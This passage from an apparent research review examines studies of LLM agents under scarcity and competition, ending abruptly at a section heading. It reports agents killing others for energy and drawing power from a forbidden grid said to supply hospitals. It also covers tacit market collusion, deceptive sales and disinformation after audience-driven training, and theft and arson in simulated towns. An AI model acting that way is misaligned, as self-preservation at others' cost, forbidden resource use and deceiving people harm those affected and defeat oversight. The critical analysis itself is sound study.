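The prompt sets no goal, but it states that the agent will "die" if its energy drops below zero and that it can "attack and kill other agents" to take their energy. At every step the agent sees its energy, its descendants, the number of steps it has survived and the names of any attackers, and it has to describe its "thoughts and feelings". An agent could easily infer from this that it is supposed to stay alive. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a similar world and notes that telling agents their remaining energy and lifetime makes mortality a salient constraint on what they do.

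Masumori and Ikegami gave GPT-4o-mini agents plentiful energy and switched off sharing and attacking. The agents reproduced without being instructed to, and their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps. In runs of 1,000 steps with sharing and attacking switched back on, agents could reproduce only while the population was below 60. GPT-4o agents shared a lot and occasionally attacked. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents attacked more when they shared less, and GPT-4.1-mini agents often tried to reproduce but rarely shared. The paper plots these patterns but does not give overall rates.

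Hunger is a doubtful explanation for the attacks in those longer runs. One agent had 343 units stored and ten energy sources in view, according to its log. Killing a neighbour also frees a place under the population limit, so an agent could have had a reason to attack other than its own survival.

### Killing for energy and dying for treasure

To create extreme scarcity, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents side by side with no energy sources and 20 units of energy each, enough for ten moves. An agent that immediately killed the other could make roughly twice as many moves, but would still starve eventually. The agents could not know this because the prompt still stated that the grid had energy sources. In some trials, the researchers added one sentence telling the agents that they were players in a simulation game.

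In another experiment, the agents' task was to go north and collect treasure within 20 steps. When the path was safe, seven of the eight models complied in every trial, and GPT-4o-mini complied in half. In the dangerous version, a poison zone lay in the way, and the prompt warned that stepping on it would soon kill the agent. The table shows the proportion of trials in which agents in the starving pairs attacked or shared, and in which agents complied with the treasure task despite the poison.

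| Model | Attacked | Attacked, "game" prompt | Shared | Complied despite poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83% |

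These percentages rest on very few trials. The paper doesn't state the number, but every rate is a multiple of one sixth, and the standard deviations reported for sharing fit six trials per condition. GPT-4o's 83% would then be five attacks in six trials, which is compatible with a true rate from 36% to almost 100%. A model that never attacked in six trials could still have a true rate as high as 46%. Even GPT-4o's drop from five attacks to one under the "game" prompt isn't conclusive, because a difference that large would occur about 8% of the time if the prompt had no effect.

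Masumori and Ikegami also conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but their results give this little support. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the smaller of the two Gemini models, attacked as often as Pro.

The treasure results have a different problem, which is that avoiding the poison may also have served the task. Agents that complied despite the poison advanced only about 6.7 cells on average, compared with 14 on the safe path, so the poison probably killed most of them before they reached the treasure. An agent that cared only about the treasure might therefore also have stopped at the edge and looked for a way round. A better test would use poison that killed agents only after they had delivered the treasure, because refusing would then protect the agent at the expense of the task.

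Neither experiment shows that an agent changed. Every trial began with new agents, and the paper gives one rate per condition, without separating the first step from later ones. The rates therefore describe how each model tends to act in an emergency, including how it reacts to the other agent. In one logged trial, an agent attacked after its partner failed to answer a message, and in another, an agent attacked after its partner attacked first.

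Masumori and Ikegami also did not test pairs of agents with plenty of energy, which would have shown how many attacks were due to scarcity. *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) includes such a comparison. In its simulation, four copies of a model had the explicit goal of surviving for 13 turns. They could draw power from a shared battery or from a forbidden grid that, according to the prompt, supplied hospitals and homes. In the versions with more power, every agent started with enough to survive without drawing any.

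Of the 11 models tested, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B almost never used the forbidden grid, however scarce power was. Some other models' agents used it even when they had enough power, up to 36 times in a run. Scarcity substantially increased use of the grid in nearly half of the models. Mohammadi and Yavari conclude that the baseline level of use depends on the model and that pressure can raise it. Their experiment can't show whether agents seek survival unprompted, but it shows that an agent may take forbidden resources when its survival isn't at stake.

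### When thinking costs energy

In the grid world, agents can think for as long as they like without penalty. In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), agents lost energy for every token they generated, including reasoning tokens. Five agents, each running a different small open-weight model, played for up to 30 rounds. In each round, every agent recommended an action for itself and each of the others. The agents then chose separately whether to attempt a job, donate energy or do nothing. The jobs were exam questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units, and agents that solved the same one split the reward. An agent with no energy left switched off, but a donation could switch it back on.

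The energy cost of a model's output was

C = 0.015 × T × √S

where T is the number of tokens and S is the size of the model, from 4 to 9. A thousand tokens therefore cost 30 units at size 4 and 45 units at size 9. When agents competed, the one running on Gemma 4 E4B (size 4) spent about 127 units per round, which implies roughly 4,200 tokens. The one running on Qwen 3.5 9B spent about 451, or some 10,000 tokens. To break even, the Gemma agent had to solve a medium job worth 500 units about once every four rounds, while the Qwen agent had to do so in nine rounds out of ten.

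The prompt gave staying active as the agents' main motivation. It also instructed each agent to maximise either its own energy (the competitive setting) or the total energy of all five agents (the cooperative setting). The table shows averages over five runs.

| Model | Size | Rounds active, competitive | Rounds active, cooperative | Earned per unit spent, competitive | Earned per unit spent, cooperative |
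|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4 | 30.0 | 23.8 | 1.39 | 0.71 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 4 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 1.13 | 0.91 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 4 | 30.0 | 28.8 | 1.42 | 0.86 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8 | 14.0 | 19.2 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 9 | 5.2 | 10.4 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

The larger models ran out sooner because they wrote more and paid more per token. When Hansen and colleagues removed the charge for size, all five agents stayed active for all 30 rounds in both settings. Removing the charge halved the price of a token for the smallest models and cut it by two-thirds for the largest. Yet the reported spending implies that no agent's output in the competitive setting changed by more than about 6%. An agent trying to stay active longer should have written less when tokens were expensive, though small models may be unable to control how long they reason.

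Discussion also shortened the agents' survival. Without it, the largest model's agent lasted 15.6 rounds in the competitive setting instead of 5.2. However, agents picked the same job more often without discussion, with clashes rising from 12.8 to 21 per run.

### Giving up energy for the group

No agent donated energy in the competitive baseline. In the cooperative version, the Gemma agent used 29% of its actions to donate, and nearly all donations went to the two largest agents. The Gemma agent switched off in two of the five cooperative runs but stayed active throughout every competitive run. The settings differed mainly in the sentence stating the goal, so whether these agents protected their own energy depended heavily on what they were told to maximise.

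The donations also served that goal poorly. The largest agent earned only 0.36 units for every unit it spent, so reviving it generally reduced the group's total. The donors may have misjudged this, or applied the instruction about staying active to one another. No agent donated when none switched off, as in the version without the size charge.

Making energy harder to earn did not make the agents destructive. With only six jobs per round instead of 12, the three smallest agents stayed active throughout every competitive run. In another version, an agent could spend 10 units to make a job worthless to whoever attempted it. Only the Qwen 3 8B agent did this, four times. But sabotage also used up the agent's turn, so agents may have avoided it because attempting a job earned more.

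Agents in the competitive setting gave one another more self-serving advice, more often recommending the same job to several others while planning something else for themselves. Agents that followed this advice would have had to split the reward, leaving more of the remaining jobs to the adviser. Some agents also asked competitors for donations, almost always without success. Agents also followed their own recommendations more often when competing than when cooperating.

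Hansen and colleagues interpret this as strategic, selfish communication. The evidence is suggestive, but some agents may have recommended clashing jobs by mistake, and all of them had instructions in their prompt to maximise their own energy. The advice is better evidence of what agents will do for an assigned goal than of selfishness that developed under pressure.

One version does test whether an agent's history affects its choices, by removing all records of earlier rounds from the prompt. Without them, the share of attempts that went to hard jobs rose from 38% to 57% in the competitive setting and from 36% to 58% in the cooperative one. Agents with a memory were more cautious, presumably because they could see how often they had failed. Their caution depends on memory, but it looks like ordinary learning about which jobs are worth attempting. The study doesn't compare early rounds with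 late ones, or test whether the caution lasts once energy is plentiful.

### Agents that rewrite their own profiles

*MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) let agents explicitly record changes in themselves. Each run places 25 characters, including a medic and a raider, in a desert where they die if they run out of water. All of them run on Claude Haiku 4.5. Each character has an original profile that lists its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals, and that it cannot edit. It also has a current profile, which starts as a copy of the original.

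Agents rate the importance of each new memory from 1 to 10. Once the ratings add up to a set threshold, the agent sees both profiles and its most important memories, and may revise the current profile. Both profiles then appear in its context on every turn.

Each agent uses 1, 2 or 3 units of water per turn to stay alive, depending on the condition, so the group needs at least 25, 50 or 75. The central source supplies about 37. At the lowest rate, that could in principle meet everyone's basic needs, although moving uses extra water and many agents may never reach the source. But agents in every condition read in the prompt that there is deliberately not enough water. The conditions therefore differ in how fast water runs out, but not in the warning of scarcity.

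Over nine runs of up to 300 turns, the agents added 111 moral boundaries to their profiles, 27 of them about self-deception. A disgraced negotiator, for example, added "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Ruthless characters sometimes promised to protect others, but less often than a simple count suggests. In one run at the lowest water cost, they gained nine boundaries overall. That gain fell to one after the researchers merged close paraphrases and counted only promises that protected others.

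Ng and colleagues compare three water costs in one set of runs. Nine of the 25 agents changed their boundaries at the lowest cost, and four did at each of the two higher costs. Every agent in the two harsher runs died, many perhaps before they could revise anything, so the lower counts don't show that thirst made agents hold to their principles. A water trader called Hale died before reflecting in six of the nine runs, but lived long enough in another to revise its profile five times.

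The number of revisions also depends on the threshold the experimenter sets. In separate 40-turn runs, five of 25 agents revised their profiles at a threshold of 40, two at 80 and one at 150.

Ng and colleagues rightly call their results preliminary. They used one model and few runs, and in no run was water plentiful or were agents left without assigned characters. Sorting boundaries into categories depended partly on one person's judgement, and the records from the nine longer runs were incomplete. Showing an agent its old and new profiles side by side may also encourage it to write about having changed. A revised profile could make drift persist, because it stays in the context after water becomes plentiful again. But nobody has tested whether agents with revised profiles act differently, and Ng and colleagues caution that an edited self-description does not establish a lasting change in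 values.

### Is it a survival instinct?

The best evidence for a survival instinct is that GPT-4o and Gemini agents killed for energy even though no one had given them a goal. Masumori and Ikegami attribute this to training on human writing, which is full of reasoning about how to survive. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) similarly links risky behaviour under survival pressure to a self-preservation characteristic in the model.

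Models that protected themselves in one task did not always do so in the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro agents killed for energy in half of the starving-pair trials but walked into the poison every time in the treasure task. Claude 3.5 Haiku agents usually avoided the poison but gave away energy while starving. With so few trials, some of these differences may be chance, but separate responses to the two situations explain them better than one general drive to survive.

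Masumori and Ikegami argue that GPT-4o's attacks may reflect a genuine instinct because the model attacked less when told it was only playing a game. But agents still died without energy in the game, and a model that was continuing a story would also be expected to respond to a new setting. The model could also have attacked less because it recognised that it was in an experiment.

A model could learn both survival reasoning and survival stories from human writing, so attributing the behaviour to that writing doesn't settle whether the agents form real goals or match sophisticated patterns either. Masumori and Ikegami leave that question open.

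The rules of the world also give agents cues about what to do. Agents on the grid can choose from only a few actions, and the prompt presents killing as a way to get energy. Masumori, Doi and colleagues later observed in *OpenLife* (2026) that artificial life research has mostly used closed worlds designed by researchers. An agent's choice in such a world is weak evidence of what it would do if nobody had listed killing as an option.

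The Energy Society provides little evidence of a survival instinct, because its prompt includes an instruction to stay active. Hansen and colleagues use "survival" only as an analogy. The MicroVerse prompt includes the line "You are not playing a part", but it also gives agents names, histories and a desert to live in, so a model may still be playing the character it was given.

Masumori and Ikegami found in preliminary trials that replacing "attack and kill" with "attack" or "attack and eliminate" made little difference, but they did not replace the word "die". An experimenter could keep all the penalties and rewards the same but describe zero energy as the end of the agent's turn, without mentioning death. If the attacks stopped, the wording probably caused them. If they continued, the experimenter could add a goal that the agent can achieve only by running out of energy. An agent that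 values its own continuation should resist that goal, while one that only follows the prompt should accept it.

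## Competition and sanctions: how rewards and enforced rules change behaviour

Agents in no danger of running out may still let their group down because it pays. Economists study this conflict with the public goods game. Ten players each have one unit, which they can keep or put into a shared pot. The experimenter triples the pot and divides it equally among all ten, including any who gave nothing. If everybody contributes, each player ends up with 3 units, and if nobody does, each has 1. But a contributed unit adds 3 units to the pot and brings only 0.3 back to the player who gave it. A player who withholds therefore gains 0.7, whatever the others do. In a group of 100, the unit brings back only 0.03, so withholding gains 0.97. With a multiplier of k and n players, the gain is

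1 − k/n

This incentive leads to lasting change in an agent only if someone acts on the results, for instance if users copy whichever assistant earns most or a developer retrains a model on whatever wins.

### Copying the assistants that earn most

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of copying in three games. The first was the public goods game with a multiplier of 2. In the second, the collective risk game, everyone receives 2 units if at least half the group contributes. In the third, the common-pool game, players harvest lightly or heavily from a stock that regrows.

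The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to design strategies for each game. Half the prompts asked for a collective strategy, using words such as "altruistic", and half for a selfish one. Each model described its strategy in words, then turned the description into a short program that chose each move based on the game's history. The programs played 20 rounds without calling the model again, which made groups of up to 256 practical.

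These instructions affected the models differently. Across every possible history of a short public goods game with four players, Claude's collective strategies cooperated 68% of the time and its selfish ones 8%. For Gemini, the figures were 39% and 14%. Groups using only Gemini's selfish strategies still did well in the public goods game, but groups with a majority of GPT's selfish strategies came close to the worst possible result.

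Willis and colleagues studied copying by simulating 512 users, each with an assistant defined by its model and its instruction. In every generation, the users played four games in random groups. Each user then compared payoffs with one other user and might copy that user's model and instruction, with a probability set by the same kind of formula used for the rule-following fishing villages. Selection was weak, so even a user with the lowest possible payoff copied one with the highest only 73% of the time. The table shows averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations, with welfare scaled from 0% (the worst possible total) to 100% (the best).

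| Game | Group size | Users with a collective instruction | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 4 | 56% | 91% |
| Common pool | 64 | 19% | 15% |

Large groups did worse partly because withholding benefits a player more in them. In the public goods game, a player gains 0.5 units by withholding in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues also suggest that small groups protect cooperation through group selection. If half the users are collective, one in 16 groups of four will consist entirely of collective users, who earn a lot and attract imitators. A group of 64 will almost never consist entirely of collective users.

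Repeated rounds may matter more than group selection. Many of the strategies cooperate only if enough others did so in the previous round. In a group of four, one contributor is a third of each other player's opponents, so it can keep the others contributing. In a group of 64, it is only one of 63 opponents and has less influence. Group selection is probably not the main reason because, when groups form at random, collective and selfish users meet the same mix of partners on average, and in any single round a contributor still earns 0.5 less than it would by withholding. Playing 16 games per generation instead of four, which evens out lucky groupings, also hardly changed the results.

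The instruction also does not fully predict behaviour. Under stronger selection, only 12% of users in common-pool groups of four had a collective instruction, yet welfare reached 94%. This is because Gemini's selfish strategies had taken over, and they manage the stock well in small groups.

In this simulation, each program follows the same rule from its first game to its last. The population shifts only because users replace one program with another, so none of this is drift. The researchers also supplied the selfish instructions at the start. Their results show which behaviour spreads when users copy what succeeds, but not whether competition would make an assistant selfish without such instructions.

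### Training for sales, votes and attention

Competition can change the model itself when a developer trains it on the messages that win. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, this way. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members who each said which version they preferred and why. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most of them preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

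They tested the trained models on 1,024 new items per task, and GPT-4o checked each message for misconduct. The table gives the results for text feedback. Its last two columns show the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged for misrepresenting the product (sales) or for disinformation (elections and social media).

| Model | Task | Wins against untrained version | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
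|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Sales | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Qwen | Elections | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Qwen | Social media | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama | Sales | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Llama | Elections | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Llama | Social media | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, comes from Qwen's social media posts, where the count rose from about 17 in 1,024 to about 49. That is far more than chance would produce. The changes in sales are much weaker evidence, since misleading pitches rose from about nine to 13 for Qwen and from 23 to 27 for Llama. Llama's disinformation on social media fell, although its posts became more popular. The abstract makes the trade-off look clearer than it was. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from Llama models trained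 by different methods.

El and Zou also count populist rhetoric as misalignment. The share of campaign statements containing it rose from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. This measure is debatable, as they partly acknowledge, because populism can reflect the public's real views.

In a repeat of the experiment that described the audience by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, misrepresentation and populism rose again on average. Disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The gain in sales carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's text in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

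The simulated audience may have rewarded invention because it judged the messages without the source material. One trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. The simulation had no customers who could complain if the case turned out to be plastic. It also had no rival firm that adapted its messages in reply, since both versions came from the same model. The training therefore shows how an audience's preferences change a model, but not how competitors respond to each other. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the change came from those preferences rather than from additional training in general.

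This change is in the models' weights, unlike the shift among Willis and colleagues' users, and it appeared on new items after training ended. El and Zou report that it occurred even though the prompts included instructions to stay truthful.

### How firms can collude without talking

An instruction may have little effect when breaking it carries no penalty. Markets are a good place to test this, because firms can profit by breaking a rule against collusion and a regulator can fine them for it. In Augustin Cournot's 1838 market model, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises.

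Suppose two firms can each make a product for 40 a unit, and the price is 100 minus their total output. If each makes 20 units, the price is 60 and each earns 400. Neither can earn more by changing only its own output. Economists call this the Cournot–Nash equilibrium and use it as the benchmark for competition between two firms. If both cut output to 15, the price rises to 70 and each earns 450, while buyers pay more for fewer units. But each firm is tempted to cheat, because making 22.5 units while the other makes 15 would earn it about 506. The firms face the same dilemma as players in a public goods game, except that their cooperation harms their customers.

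With two such products, the firms can also divide the market. If each supplies 30 units of a different product at a price of 70, it earns 900, compared with 800 from competing in both. Lin, Ojha and colleagues reported in 2024 that firms run by GPT models divided the market without exchanging messages or being asked to collude.

### Stated rules against enforced rules

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, used the same kind of market to compare rules that a prompt merely states with rules that software enforces. Two firms sold two products over repeated rounds, each with the instruction to maximise its long-run profit. They ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three same-model and three mixed pairs. There were 90 runs under each of three arrangements:

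- **No rules.** The prompt contained only the market and the goal.
- **Stated rules.** A notice prohibited coordination, dividing the market and restricting output, and warned that regulators might be watching.
- **Enforced rules.** Software checked the firms' output each round. It could issue a warning, take 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, or suspend a firm.

The researchers measured how concentrated each product's supply was by adding up the squares of the firms' market shares. The sum is 0.5 when two firms share a product equally and 1 when one firm supplies all of it. They also measured how far each firm specialised in one product. Firms with different costs specialise a little even when they compete, so both measures count only the excess over the Cournot–Nash level. The researchers used the two measures together to place each run in a tier from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe).

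| Measure | No rules | Stated rules | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Excess concentration | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Excess specialisation (more specialised firm) | 137% | 125% | 27% |
| Total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Enforcement lowered the average tier in all six pairs. The notice alone made almost no difference overall, but the tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for pairs of Grok firms and rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for pairs of GPT-5 Mini firms. Each of these figures comes from only 15 runs, so chance may explain part of both changes.

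Stated rules can have more effect on what models say they would do than on what they do. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities*, asked agents to rate on a seven-point scale their willingness to help, donate, recycle and so on. Of the four kinds of policy described in the prompt, regulatory enforcement raised the ratings most consistently across five older models. These agents gave up nothing by choosing a high rating, whereas a firm that obeyed the notice in the market could lose profit.

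Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the effect of enforcement with a simple condition. Colluding stops paying when

pS ≥ Δπ

where p is the chance that the evidence triggers a penalty, S is the expected loss from that penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. In the invented market above, dividing the products gains each firm 100 a round, and a 35% fine on a profit of 900 costs it 315. A firm that expects such a fine in more than about a third of rounds does better to compete.

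The firms read the rules but did not always comply. In 81 of the 90 runs, at least one firm received a warning or a penalty, and the software imposed 427 fines in all. In those 81 runs, the first sanction took effect around the fifth round. Penalties that firms had received, or seen their rival receive, may therefore have affected their behaviour more than the announcement that penalties were possible.

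The two conditions also differ in more than the penalties. Under enforcement, each firm read a new notice every round with its own status, its rival's status and advice to "diversify across commodities". Firms under stated rules read the same fixed text throughout. Some firms under enforcement may have diversified because of this advice on how to comply. Lee and colleagues argue that experimenters should make features such as governance separate settings so that they can isolate the effect of each. Here, that would mean sending some firms the same notices without ever taking their money.

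It is also unclear how much customers gained. The tiers measure how firms divide products, not how much they make in total. In the invented market, two firms that each made 15 units of both products would earn 900 each, as much as from dividing the market, yet they would look no more concentrated or specialised than competitors. The software checked for firms that kept matching each other's output, but the tier would not record this kind of collusion. Profits were 16% lower under enforcement than with no rules, which could reflect lower prices, fines or both.

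### Agents that choose whether to live with sanctions

Agents can also use their own resources to enforce rules. In the fishing villages, any agent could punish another, and the towns of *Emergence World* let agents vote on laws. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), agents chose each round whether sanctions would apply to them.

Seven agents played 15 rounds of a public goods game. At the start of each round, each agent joined either a group that allowed sanctions or one that did not. It then chose how many of its 20 tokens to put into that group's pot, which the software multiplied by 1.6 and shared among the members. Members of the sanctioning group could then pay one token to either give another member one token or take three away. They had 20 extra tokens for this. The paper describes the extra tokens as a benefit of membership, which would have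 been a reason to join, but the average payoffs it reports are possible only if agents in both groups received the extra tokens.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Choices of sanctioning group | Contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% |
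| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% |

The bottom five rows are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability can undermine cooperation. The gap between the two kinds of model is large, but all the reasoning models came from OpenAI and date from early 2025 or before, and two of the rows rest on a single run. In o3-mini, however, more reasoning effort went with higher average contributions, although the high-effort version also had the most free riders.

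Punishment doesn't seem to explain why the other models cooperated. In the 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach that this design is based on, people punished more often than they rewarded. GPT-4o agents used almost only rewards, and Llama agents punished about once for every 17 rewards. GPT-4o-mini agents chose the group without sanctions about 41% of the time but always contributed more than five tokens. o3-mini agents at medium effort always joined the sanctioning group but contributed little more than half their tokens.

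These patterns suggest that much of the cooperation came from the models' base dispositions, though the possibility of punishment may also have helped. The design can't separate these explanations because the agents chose their own groups. Agents that already tend to contribute may prefer a group with sanctions, so any difference between the two groups could reflect that tendency as well as the effect of sanctions. Assigning agents to groups at random would remove this problem.

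### When the sanctions stop

Enforcement might teach an agent a lasting habit, or it might only make one choice more rewarding while it is in place. Lifting the sanctions partway through a run would help show which, but neither Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues nor Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report doing this. Gupta and colleagues lifted them only in runs with rule-following programs.

The limited evidence suggests that agents respond to payoffs. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues interpret compliance as the most profitable reply to the penalties, which doesn't require a firm to adopt the rule as its own. In one of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' examples, an o1-mini agent explained that it was contributing nothing because its group had "no mechanism to enforce or encourage cooperation". This implies that the agent would have acted differently under sanctions, though a model's stated reason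 may not be the real cause of its choice. The contributions of o1-mini agents also declined over the run, which could be drift or each agent's reaction to how little the others gave.

A habit could still form in the market experiment, because each firm writes plans and insights after every round and reads them before the next. To test this, an experimenter could end enforcement halfway through and tell the firms, because a firm that still expected fines would have reason to comply. If the firms had only been responding to the fines, they would divide the market again straight away, whereas drift held in memory would keep them supplying both products. The experimenter would need to watch for more than a round or two, because a firm with a habit of competing might drop it as soon as it tried specialising and saw its profit rise.

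## Emergence World: fifteen days in five simulated towns

An agent at work may face persuasive peers, scarce resources, rivals and rules at once. Akkil and colleagues combined these pressures in *Emergence World*, a set of five simulated towns that could each run for 15 days. The researchers work for Emergence AI, a New York company that builds agent systems for businesses. They published the results in a company post in May 2026 and then in a longer paper.

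Agents running on Claude committed no crimes in a town with only Claude agents, but in a town shared with agents running on other models they "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft", according to the post by Akkil and colleagues. The researchers call this normative drift, meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of the population around it. The term is broader than behavioural drift because it also covers a change that appears at once and ends as soon as the other agents leave.

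### Life in the towns

Every town had the same ten residents, with the same names, professions and goals. They could visit more than 40 places and use over 120 tools, many of which worked only in one place. For example, an agent had to be at the town hall to vote. The towns followed New York's time and weather, and agents could read live news and search the internet. Each agent had a log, a diary and a record of relationships. It also had a "soul", a short list of core beliefs that took priority over everything else in its context.

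Agents lost energy constantly and died when their energy reached zero. Recharging cost credits, and each agent started with three. Every few days, agents could pitch their achievements to one another and vote on who deserved new credits. They could also give credits away or steal them, and one theft took all the victim's credits, up to ten.

A proposal passed once seven of the ten agents supported it, counting its author. A separate language model then carried it out by amending the constitution, moving credits, or creating or removing an agent.

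Three tools let agents punch each other, steal credits and set fire to buildings. The tool descriptions called these acts illegal or criminal, but other parts of the prompt encouraged them. Agents had a need called influence, which they could restore by writing good blog posts or by punching someone. The conflict mediator, Anchor, had instructions to use "physical confrontations", and the intelligence specialist, Blackbox, had instructions to "take what you can". Blackbox could therefore break the rule against theft while arguably still following its instructions.

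Four of the towns each ran on a single model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. In the fifth, two agents ran on Claude, two on GPT-5-mini, three on Grok and three on Gemini.

| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Votes on proposals | New constitutional articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 332, with 98% in favour | 32 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | Moderate number, 55–85% in favour | 12 |
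| Grok | 0 (dead within 4 days) | 183 | Few, mostly in favour | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (dead within 7 days) | 2 | None | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 or 237 | Most of any town, about 55% in favour | 15 |

### Two towns that ran out of energy

Avaz's *Užasavajuća simulacija otkrila pravu istinu* describes the Grok town as collapsing in a spiral of violence and retaliation, with 106 assaults, 71 thefts and 6 arsons. But agents in these towns could die only by running out of energy or by a vote to remove them, so the assaults themselves killed nobody. The thefts may have led to deaths by leaving victims unable to pay for a recharge.

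The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crime but died because, according to Akkil and colleagues, they failed to take the actions they needed to survive. They did little else. Only 23.5% of the buildings were visited by three or more agents, and only 21.4% of the standard tools were used by three or more, compared with 88.2% and 72.6% in the Claude town. The published account doesn't establish whether the agents failed to earn credits or had credits and didn't go home to recharge.

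Every agent's prompt warned in capital letters that the agent would die at zero energy. The GPT-5-mini agents still let their energy run out, which is evidence against a general survival instinct, although they may have had such an instinct and been too disorganised to act on it.

Live Science's headline, *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, fits the Gemini town poorly. Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds* reports 111 arsons and 507 physical conflicts there, which leaves about 65 thefts among the town's 683 crimes. Of these crimes, only theft brought in credits. Some of the violence was rewarded, because punching restored influence, but burning a building did not raise an agent's energy.

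### The town that nearly always voted yes

The Claude agents approved almost every proposal, even though they were instructed not to "simply vote 'for' everything". Akkil and colleagues call this rubber-stamping, with high participation and hardly any dissent.

The voting rules may account for some of the missing dissent. A proposal passed automatically once six agents besides its author had voted for it. The 58 proposals received 332 votes, an average of 5.7 each, so the other three agents usually didn't vote. Some opposition went unrecorded if supporters tended to vote first, but if the order was random, the agents who didn't vote would have resembled those who did, and 98% is a fair estimate of how much the agents agreed.

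Ten copies of one model may also agree because each would have said yes alone, though copies don't always agree. The Gemini agents often voted against one another. Some of the Claude town's laws came almost directly from the role prompts. Flora, the resource strategist, had instructions to push for taxes and penalties that would make inaction expensive. On the first day, it proposed an inaction tax, which the town passed.

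### Did Claude agents learn crime from their neighbours?

The two Claude agents in the mixed town were Kade, a risk researcher, and Lovely, the community anchor. Together they committed 3 violations in 8,168 actions, or 0.04%. Kade committed all three on day 10, after Flora, which ran on Gemini in this town, had burned Kade's home and the library twice each. Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. The paper doesn't count threats as crimes, so by its definition the Claude agents committed two crimes.

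Chance alone could produce a difference this small. Kade broke no rules in the Claude town, but it took only 1,826 actions there, compared with 4,122 in the mixed town. If every action in both towns carried the same tiny chance of a violation, all three violations would fall in the mixed town one time in three, because (4,122 / 5,948)³ is 0.33. The three violations were also part of one quarrel, so they are closer to a single event, which would fall in the mixed town 69% of the time.

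Provocation is a better explanation than chance, though. None of the other nine agents in the Claude town committed a crime either, and nobody there had their home burned down. Akkil and colleagues call Kade's acts retaliatory. A fresh Claude agent might respond to an arsonist in the same way on its first day. If so, the mixed town revealed a base disposition that was never tested in the peaceful town. The researchers could check by exposing copies of Kade from both towns to the same arson.

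The post suggests instead that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. It would be evidence of learning if Kade had stolen from someone who had done Kade no harm, or had kept stealing after the quarrel ended. But both thefts were from Flora, and Kade committed no further violations in the run.

Lovely had lived in the same town for as long without breaking any rules. On day 12, it published a statistical analysis of the residents' behaviour with four predictions to be scored later. It also worked on a brick monument to agents that had died.

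### Grok's tenfold drop

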